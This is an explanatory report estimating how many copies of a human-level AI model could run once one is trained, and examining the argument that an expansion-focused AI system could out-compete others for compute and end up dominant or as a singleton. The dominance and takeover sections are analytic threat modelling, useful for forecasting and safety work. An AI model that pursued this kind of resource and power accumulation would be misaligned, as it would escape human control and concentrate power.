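# How fast advanced AI systems multiply once one exists, and whether one of them could dominate the rest

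## The two claims and what counts as one AI system

Forecasts about advanced AI depend heavily on how many advanced systems there will be and who will control them. Most of the discussion centers on two claims. The multiplication claim is that once one human-level AI system exists, many more can follow quickly, because running or copying a system costs far less than building the first. A human-level system is one that can do nearly any task a skilled person can do at a computer. The dominance claim is that a system that puts its own growth ahead of everything else could out-compete the others for computing power and other resources.

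Someone can hold both claims, expecting the number of systems to grow rapidly while control of them becomes more concentrated. Whether the claims contradict each other depends on what counts as one system, since a million copies of one program could be counted as a million systems or as one.

### From one training run to a million copies

A developer makes a modern AI model by training a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, a one-time computation, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised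 chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A shorter stage, post-training, then prepares the model for use, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics. The result is a file of weights, which can be copied like any other large file.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from AI chips, that goes into this work. Engineers measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and each token requires another round of arithmetic. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use many more tokens on hard problems and so need more inference.

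A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies share the same weights, but each has its own instructions, its own documents and its own record of the work so far. One copy can draft a contract while another debugs a website, and neither has any access to the other's work unless somebody connects them. ("One-time" is a slight simplification. Developers go on adjusting models after release, but they can do so without repeating the expensive main stage.)

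The model is also only one part of what a customer buys. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, tools and a goal, and agents can start further copies themselves. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper by two law professors and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib), gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task, according to its developer.

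Suppose a company has trained one human-level model and runs a million copies of it for thousands of customers. Some copies keep accounts, some write software, and some negotiate prices with suppliers. This company is the example for the rest of the report.

### The multiplication claim

The claim comes in two forms, which people often run together.

One version of the claim that advanced AI systems multiply quickly is that the owner of the first system can run many copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes this in his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the developer can reuse the resources that trained the model to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls the result a "country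 of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei's definition requires a model that outdoes Nobel Prize winners across most relevant fields, but the reasoning about copies also applies to less capable models, as long as training takes far more compute than running one copy.

The other form of the claim is that other developers will soon have an equal system of their own. This means that the lag, the time between the first system of a given ability and a rival's equal, will be short. Cheap copying is a much weaker reason to believe this form of the claim, because a rival that trains its own model from scratch has to pay for training again, however little the leader pays for each extra copy.

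Rivals have cheaper ways to catch up. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. It also notes that distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier. The other way is to obtain the leading model's weights. If the owner publishes them, making it an open-weight model, anyone may download and run it, and the owner cannot recall it. Thieves could also take the weights and run the model themselves. Either way, the lag shrinks to the time it takes to obtain the file and find enough chips to run it.

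One form can occur without the other. If copying is fast and the lag is long, the company in the example commands a million skilled workers while its competitors have none. If the lag is short instead, five or ten companies each command a million. The total number of copies might be the same in both cases if chips are the bottleneck, but power would be distributed very differently.

### The dominance claim

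An expansion-focused system is one that spends what it gains on more compute, more copies and more resources before anything else. The claim that such a system would come to dominate is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems differ in how much of what they gain they spend on growth.
2. Growth compounds, because the resources a system gains help it to gain more.
3. The resources are limited, so past some point one system's growth comes at the expense of others.
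4. Nobody stops the fastest grower.
5. Therefore the fastest grower ends up with most of the resources.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose two systems start with equal amounts of compute, and one doubles its holdings every year while the other doubles every two years. After ten years the faster one has grown 1,024-fold and the slower one 32-fold, so the faster one holds 97 percent of their combined compute. A modest difference in habits, if it lasts, is enough to produce this gap without any attack or sabotage.

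The first premise is about how much a system spends on expansion, which is different from how eagerly it copies itself. Copying is only one way to spend, and sometimes a bad one, because a system that fills its chips with idle copies has less left for better hardware or for research into cheaper inference. The premise also doesn't specify who makes the spending decisions. The million copies might only do tasks for customers, while the company's managers put every dollar of revenue into new data centres. For the argument, the company and its copies together would then count as the expansion-focused system.

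The third premise rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI agent, whatever its goal, needs money, energy and above all compute, without which it cannot run. This gives systems with quite different goals a reason to acquire the same chips. The thesis does not show that the supply of chips is fixed. While supply is growing quickly, a slow-growing system can lose its share of the total and still have more chips every year.

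The fourth premise is broad. Rivals, governments, customers and the system's owner might each intervene, and the conclusion holds only if all of them fail or do not try.

### Where the ideas come from

Both claims are older than the technology people now apply them to. In March 1994 the economist Robin Hanson set out versions of both for "uploads", software models of individual human brains. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, pointed out that a copied mind needs no upbringing or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for it, and copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He expected that lineages too reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and that those that copied for its own sake would also lose out in the long run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a world with one agency in charge a "singleton",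 first in informal remarks published in 2002 and then more fully in Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, which appeared in a journal in 2006. In late 2008 Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, argued there that the first project to emulate a brain could go from thousands of hired experts to millions of copies with exactly the same initial aims. Yudkowsky added that the leader would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail" and that the advantage "snowballs". Hanson doubted that the lead would be much more than a year, and replied that everyone else with wealth could invest in research too. Two years later Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that in a competitive market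 even a modest edge in productivity would let one lineage of copies outbid the rest for computing resources, unless a singleton prevented it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the copying argument to trained AI models and estimated that the first developer could have several hundred million copies.

Most of this early work is about emulated people, so it may not fully apply to trained models. An upload starts with a person's loyalties and wish to go on living, but a trained model's dispositions come from its training, and its copies needn't care about one another or about having successors.

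### Four ways to count

"The number of AI systems" has at least four possible meanings, and almost every one gives a different count for the company with its million copies.

| Unit | Count in the example | Where the count matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running copies | 1,000,000 | How much work the copies can do at once |
| Distinct models | 1 | How far a single flaw or talent spreads |
| Controlling organisations | 1, or thousands if each customer counts | Who can redirect the copies or switch them off |
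| Independent sets of aims | Anywhere from 1 to a million | Who competes with whom |

Running copies are the natural unit for the owner's side of the multiplication claim, but the count is unstable because the company could halve it tonight and restore it by morning. The count also ignores speed, so a copy that works ten times as fast as another still counts once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) faces the same problem in counting AI individuals, since developers can clone, fork and move them between machines. It considers adding up the computation across all systems instead. This avoids having to decide what counts as one individual, but the total means little until someone works out what a given number of operations amounts to, and it depends heavily on how busy the chips are.

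Counting models is simpler in the example, but it gets harder when the company adapts its model for a bank by training it further on the bank's records. The new weights differ slightly from the old, and whether they count as a second model is a matter of convention. The count is more informative when rival companies train their own models. If five companies have each trained a human-level model, there are five models, probably with different weaknesses, even if each company runs only a thousand copies.

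Customers and the company share control of the copies. Customers choose the tasks, while the company holds the weights and the chips and can withdraw a copy from any customer or retrain the model they all use. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the link between an AI's action and the human principal behind it, and the thousands of customers may well be the right principals to count for legal liability. The company matters more for the dominance claim because it decides where the next million chips go. If it published the weights, the number of controlling organisations could quickly rise to hundreds without anyone training a new model.

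Independent sets of aims are the hardest of the four to count, and the dominance claim depends on them most. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thick identity" for the task of sorting AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They imagine an assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, with other companies' models helping, and ask whether the household has dealt with one agent or eighteen. The group might share one goal, have competing goals, or have some of each. The million copies raise the same difficulty. They have thousands of aims if we count by task, since a copy bargaining for a buyer and a copy bargaining for a seller pursue opposite results, but they might have only one if we count by whatever dispositions training left in their shared weights.

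Philosophers have not agreed on where one AI mind ends and the next begins. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares a view that looks for a mind within each running instance with one that groups together all instances of a model that show the same character. On the second view, a million copies could be a single mind, though that mind may hold contradictory beliefs at the same moment in different conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) relays a list of six coherent ways to draw the line: by weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, or the whole system of model and surrounding software. For forecasting, the boundary matters less than whether the copies would act together when something was at stake, which experiments can partly test.

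Aims also distinguish the two possible end states. The outcome is unipolar if one AI system, or one group with a common aim, controls the future, and multipolar if several independent systems or groups share control. A billion copies could exist in either outcome. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the problem of estimating the chance of a unipolar outcome, given at least one strategic, power-seeking AI of general ability.

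Bostrom's singleton is a broader idea than a unipolar outcome. He defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not involve AI, and either a democratic world republic or a dictatorship could qualify. It may contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom also allows for a singleton that arises because all advanced cultures come to hold the same values.

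By this definition, an AI system could dominate in the sense the claim describes and still be far from a singleton. A company that owned 60 percent of the world's AI chips would have most of the compute, but it would still pay taxes, answer to courts and draw electricity from a grid that a government could shut off. To become a singleton, it would have to use its resources to gain the power to stop anyone from taxing it, holding it to account in court or cutting off its electricity.

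## Why another copy costs so little

Once the company in the example has trained its model, it can use the same chips to run copies. We can estimate how many copies they could run from two rules of thumb about the arithmetic a language model performs.

### From training chips to copies

To process one token, the computer uses each of a model's parameters, or weights, in about one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training begins with the same forward pass, but the computer then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. Training therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a rule that the chip company MatX credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

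Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, T the training time in seconds, and r the number of tokens each copy produces per second.

1. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP.
2. The chips finished in T seconds, so together they performed 6 × N × D ÷ T FLOP/s.
3. One copy needs 2 × N × r FLOP/s.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives 3 × D ÷ (r × T) copies.

A model's size doesn't affect how many copies its training chips can run. Each copy of a larger model takes more computing power to run, but training that model in the same time also takes proportionally more chips.

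Suppose the company trained on 15 trillion tokens for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy produces 10 tokens a second. The formula gives 45 trillion ÷ 86.4 million, or about 520,000 copies. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the chips perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and each copy uses 2 × 10¹². With a trillion parameters, both figures are ten times larger, so the number of copies is the same.

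According to *Inference economics of language models*, by the research group Epoch AI, developers once considered a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, at about 10 tokens a second. Reasoning models and agents have since made much higher speeds useful.

### What changes the count

Each row below changes one assumption in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Copies on the training chips |
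| --- | --- |
| Original example | 520,000 |
| 33 trillion training tokens | 1,150,000 |
| Training lasts 200 days | 260,000 |
| Each copy produces 100 tokens a second | 52,000 |
| Chips do a quarter as much useful arithmetic in inference as in training | 130,000 |
| Reinforcement learning takes 32 percent of all training compute | 770,000 |

The number of training tokens and the length of the training run determine how many chips the developer needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, so the second row is realistic. A longer training run lowers the count because fewer chips can finish the same job.

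Running each copy faster mostly changes how the work is divided among copies. The chips in the example can produce 5.2 million tokens a second, whether 520,000 copies write 10 each or 52,000 write 100 each. In practice, the chips would run somewhat fewer than 52,000 of the faster copies, because serving each user faster raises the cost per token.

Chips never reach their full theoretical speed. If they fall short by the same fraction in training and inference, this cancels out too, but they usually fall further short in inference. A copy writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch weights from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Engineers get around this by running many copies in a batch, so that the chips fetch the weights once for all of them. *All About Transformer Inference*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that one type of Google chip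 needs a batch of about 240 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for most of the model. Many services can't gather that many requests without slowing responses for everyone.

DeepSeek's own service offers a check on the formula. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts 100,000 chip-hours at 3.75 percent of the compute DeepSeek spent on pre-training (the main stage of training) for the model behind R1-Zero. That implies pre-training took about 2.7 million chip-hours to process a little under 15 trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, each chip should be able to generate about 4,700 tokens a second.

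The actual figure was a little under a quarter of the prediction. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reposts company figures showing that an average of about 1,800 chips generated 168 billion tokens over one day in February 2025, or roughly 1,070 per chip per second. The chips also processed 266 billion tokens of new input that day, and counting those brings the total to nearly 60 percent of the prediction. Later measurements on DeepSeek models, using different Nvidia chips, reached 2,200 output tokens per chip per second at vLLM and about 2,800 in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The formula is therefore optimistic by a factor of two to four.

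At the rent DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour, the same figures work out to 52 cents per million tokens written. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second around the clock would cost about 45 cents a day. The pre-training run would cost about $5.3 million at the same rent, not counting experiments or salaries.

#### Memory and long contexts

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the context. Long contexts also use more memory, because chips must hold a separate record of what each copy has read and written, called the KV cache.

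*How To Scale Your Model* works through the example of LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Its weights, which all copies share, take up 26 gigabytes. Each copy also needs its own cache, which takes up 6.7 gigabytes for a context of 8,192 tokens, so the caches for four copies take up about as much memory as the weights. Eight chips with a total of 128 gigabytes have room for about 15 copies. With a cache one fifth the size, 64 copies fit, and the theoretical output rises from under 800 tokens a second to about 3,750.

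Developers have found ways to shrink the cache much further. At a context of a million tokens, the largest DeepSeek-V4 model needs 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 percent as much arithmetic per token. Chips used for training also have memory to spare once training ends. Training a 13-billion-parameter model can take around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results alone, and inference needs to keep almost none of them.

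Because memory matters so much, FLOP/s is an imperfect guide to how many copies a fleet can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks, increases training compute without adding parameters, so a copy needs no more compute per token than before. If the developer still wants to finish training in 100 days, it needs more chips, which can later run more copies. If it trains for longer on the same chips, the number of copies it can run doesn't change.

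For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning was a small addition to pre-training, but its share may grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to solve chess puzzles to find the best way to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. It is hard to know whether the same share would suit a model thousands of times larger. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens in each step of reinforcement learning, so a thousand steps would use roughly 3 trillion tokens.

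Reinforcement learning can also increase the number of tokens each task takes. A single attempt in MiMo's training used between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. At 10 tokens a second, a copy would need three to four hours to write that many. The company would have more copies, but each would finish fewer tasks per day unless it ran faster.

The formula also leaves out chips that were not used in the final training run. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer in that position could move many more chips to inference than the formula counts.

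### Train once, deploy many

An AI developer pays for training once, however many copies of the model it runs. Surgeons, by contrast, each have to go through medical school, and training the thousandth costs about as much as training the first. A training run that cost $500 million, spread over 520,000 copies, comes to less than $1,000 per copy, so it is worthwhile to spend far more on training one model than anyone would spend on training one person.

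Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The first step in the argument is that a developer with twice the inference compute can run twice as many copies of the same model and get twice the output. The developer would use the extra chips differently only if that were better, so output should at least double. This assumes that there is enough separate work for the new copies and that prices hold up as the supply of AI labour grows.

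The developer can also use extra compute to train a better model. Epoch AI assumes that training and inference compute can substitute for each other, so that a developer that multiplies training compute by x can divide inference compute by xᵃ and still get the same output. Together with the first assumption, this makes output proportional to I × Cᵃ, where I is inference compute and C is training compute.

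Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that a is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If a is 1, doubling both kinds of compute doubles the amount of inference and also doubles what each unit of inference achieves, so output rises fourfold. If a is 0.5, output still rises about 2.8-fold. Any value above zero gives increasing returns.

In human economies, twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce twice as much, and if some of them do research, they also improve the technology everyone uses. AI systems can benefit from research in the same way, but they can also be copied, which a company can't do with its best engineer.

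Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them to run and train more AI. Each time the number of chips doubles, training compute eventually doubles as well. This raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating. The model ignores wear on the chips and assumes output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

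The weakest assumption is that training and inference compute stay interchangeable. Known techniques allow developers to trade one for the other over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) at most. Epoch AI points out that increasing returns don't need an unlimited range, since a developer can scale both kinds of compute together and keep their ratio within bounds. But the increasing returns must eventually end, because no model can write an original token with less than about one operation, and for many tasks a better model will at some point stop helping much. The argument therefore supports increasing returns only for an unknown number of doublings.

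### How much to spend on training

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference, even though each extra copy costs little to run.

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much compute for training lets it use a tenth as much for inference, it could train a better model with 10 units and serve its users equally well with another 10. Its total compute use would fall from 101 units to 20. Likewise, a developer that uses too much compute for training could reduce its total by using less for training and more for inference.

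The best split of compute between training (C) and inference (I) depends on a, the exponent from the previous argument. Output is proportional to I × Cᵃ, so for a fixed total of C + I it is highest when C = a × I. If a is 1, half the compute should go to training. If a is 2, ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same output by a factor of 100, and two thirds of the total should go to training. The best split would give one use more than ten times as much compute as the other only if a were above 10 or below 0.1, and the techniques that Epoch AI reviews give values much closer to 1.

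Company spending looks broadly similar. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. These figures only loosely support the theory, because spending on research and training covers many experiments as well as the models customers use. Developers also have to guess future demand, and may run out of ways to make inference cheaper.

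Each copy costs very little to run even when a developer spends as much on inference as on training, because that spending is divided among so many copies. In the example, 520,000 copies running for 100 days use exactly as much compute as the training run did, because the formula defines the number of copies that way. Each copy therefore uses about two millionths of the training compute.

The balance also affects how developers design models. The Chinchilla rule, from 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model from a given training budget. A developer that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on more data, because each query then takes less compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives Llama-2-7B as an example, with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter. In the formula,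 the extra tokens raise the number of copies.

Developers can also shift compute from training to running the model, letting a weaker model think for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this can help smaller models beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems, though the gains depend on the task and the method. If the first human-level system relied heavily on longer thinking, it would start with far fewer useful copies than the formula suggests.

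### The physical footprint of a copy

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objected to the common assumption that people can clone an AI system as often as they like. He wrote that modern systems have "a highly non-trivial physical footprint". They needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters, and he expected future systems to need more, so making many copies would be challenging.

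Barak also estimated the running cost. A person speaks about 200 tokens a minute, but a system doing a person's job would also have to think, and might need to make several attempts and pick the best. He put the total at 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour, which would cost $10 to $100 for each trillion parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters would then cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, and he thought a system at the top of that range was unlikely to replace workers at scale.

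He was right that copying the file does not create the chips to run it, but the dozens of chips that hold the weights can serve many copies at once. A company with 30,000 chips could run only 1,000 copies if each needed 30 chips to itself, but it can run half a million if each group of 30 chips serves 500 copies. DeepSeek's service generated 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, which implies that around 90,000 responses were in progress at a time on its 1,800 or so chips, or about 50 per chip.

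The cost estimate has turned out to be less accurate. DeepSeek-V3 has about 700 billion parameters, so by Barak's rule a person's worth of tokens would cost $7 to $70 an hour. At DeepSeek's price of 52 cents per million tokens, they cost 5 to 52 cents an hour. The cost is lower partly because the model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, as *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) explains, although the chips still have to store all of them. DeepSeek's early-2025 models could not do most people's jobs, and a model that can may cost much more to run. But it would have to cost about 2,000 times as much per token to reach $1,000 an hour at the upper end of Barak's range.

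The chips each copy needs limit how quickly the number of copies can grow after the first wave. The company can start its first few hundred thousand copies as soon as training ends, because the chips are already in place. After that it needs either more chips, which it may have to wait for, or a model that uses the existing ones more efficiently. DeepSeek produced a more efficient model within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model performs about as well as the largest V4 base model while using 8 or 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If arithmetic were the only limit, the same chips could run three to six times as many copies.

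## How many copies the first developer could run

The company in the example could run about 520,000 copies on the chips that trained its model. Published estimates, some for a single developer and some for the whole world, range from tens of thousands to nearly 2 billion. Forecasters disagree mainly about which chips to include and how much work a copy must do to count as one worker.

### Estimates from the size of the training run

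In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it. He started from a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 115 days, which requires a combined 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s from the chips. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he applied the Chinchilla rule, which gives about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Generating each token then takes 10¹² FLOP, so the chips can generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

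Davidson guessed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and training data of the model before, and so estimated that the developer could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Parameters cancel out of the formula for the number of copies, so all of this growth comes from the data. GPT-5 would have needed 100 trillion training tokens and GPT-6 a quadrillion. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion, so at least one major developer has scaled up its data much more slowly than Davidson assumed.

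Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much higher estimate in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected developers to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once they had human-level AI, and soon afterwards to run them at ten times human speed. Part of the difference comes from his assumption that a person's internal monologue runs at about 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. That assumption alone would raise an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to 1.8 million.

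The larger part is his assumption that the compute needed to generate a token stays flat as models improve, because efficiency gains cancel out the growth in model size. Suppose training compute grows 10,000-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model has 100 times the parameters and 100 times the training tokens, so its training chips can run 100 times as many copies. If the compute per generated token doesn't rise, they can run 10,000 times as many.

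Karnofsky's 2022 estimate of several hundred million copies uses a different measure, the number that could run for about a year each on the same total compute that training had used. He took his inputs from a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with biology. His result follows from numbers of roughly this size. If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and a copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so the training compute could run about 320 million copies for a year. Chips that finished such a training run in 100 days could run over a billion copies at once. His estimate is high because the imagined training run is about 30,000 times the size of GPT-4's, while each copy needs only about ten times the computing power of one of Davidson's.

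Other forecasters expect fewer but faster copies. Amodei's "millions" of copies would each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so together they might do the thinking of hundreds of millions of people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its compute. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains before then.

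In late 2024, forecasters who tried several of these methods got estimates ranging from tens of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. They also proposed a correction for AI systems that use tokens less efficiently than people do. If a system needs 1,000 tokens where a person would need one, the simple calculation overstates the number of human-equivalents by a factor of 1,000.

Most of these estimates assume that the developer will use its training chips to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls this "irregular" when the copies are meant to build a better AI system. A developer with that aim would want many of its chips for experiments and for training the next model. It could still run copies on the chips that serve its customers, but this would reduce the capacity available to those customers.

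### Estimates from the tokens OpenAI already produces

Another approach starts from the work AI systems do now. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day and divides that by the number of tokens in a human working day.

They estimated the daily tokens in two ways:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and used about 44 percent of it for inference. Allowing for the low efficiency of inference, those chips could do about 10²⁵ useful FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
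2. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Outside software that calls the model directly might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the median is at least the right order of magnitude.

The human working day is harder to measure. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought, so Denain and colleagues also looked at tasks.

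METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would be enough for only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining both measures, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of measure, because the token count for a working day ranges from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. Better data on OpenAI's chips would not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

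The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Seven million digital workers could not have replaced seven million employees, because employees' jobs also include tasks the model did badly or not at all. This limit would mostly disappear for a human-level system, but it might use a very different number of tokens per task.

The same measures can be used to estimate how many human workers the example company's copies would equal. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second around the clock produces 864,000 tokens a day. That is the output of 3.6 people based on thinking speed, or of at most about one person, and perhaps only a tenth of one, based on GPT-5's performance on METR's tasks. The company's 520,000 copies would therefore do the work of 1.9 million people by the first measure and 56,000 to 560,000 by the second. Real inference services fall short of the formula by a factor of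 two to four, which would lower all of these estimates.

Some forecasters divide a developer's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though researchers are very unsure of it. On that basis, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would support only about 100,000 brains running continuously, or 350,000 if each worked an eight-hour day. The median of 7 million is about 60 times the continuous figure and 20 times the eight-hour one. The brain method gives fewer workers because it assumes each one needs far more arithmetic than a language model performs. A model that takes 600 billion FLOP per token and writes 10 tokens a second uses 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the estimate for a brain.

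### How many agents the world's chips could run

A year later, Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents all the AI chips in production could run. Li and Bye started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They used the projections for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They counted each continuously running session of a leading model as one agent.

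The result was 33 to 171 million agents at once, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

With an efficient open-weight model, the number is much larger. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, matching the working hours of 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. This comparison covers only hours worked, and on difficult work an hour from a cheaper model may be worth much less than an hour from a leading one.

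These figures are for the world's supply of new chips, and no single developer owns all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. A developer with a tenth of the hardware could run 3 to 17 million leading agents if it used all its chips for inference, and about half that if it used half of them for training. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips idle for a while.

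Some agents might also have no paying work. Li and Bye estimate that if only a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far or prices fall, many of the agents that could run will not.

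| Estimate | Chips counted | What counts as one | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Those that trained GPT-4 | A copy writing 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | One developer's, at the arrival of human-level AI | A person thinking 100 tokens a minute | Perhaps 100 million |
| Karnofsky | Enough to repeat the training computation | A copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
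| AI 2027 | 6 percent of a leading company's, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | A human working day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, leading models | The world's, from memory shipped 2025–2027 | An agent that never stops running | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | The same | 1.9 billion |

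A few million human-equivalents seems a reasonable central guess for what a single developer could run in 2026 or 2027, if a human-level model uses about as many tokens per task as current models do. That assumption is the biggest source of doubt about the first form of the multiplication claim, in which one owner runs many copies at once.

### If the first human-level system needs far more inference

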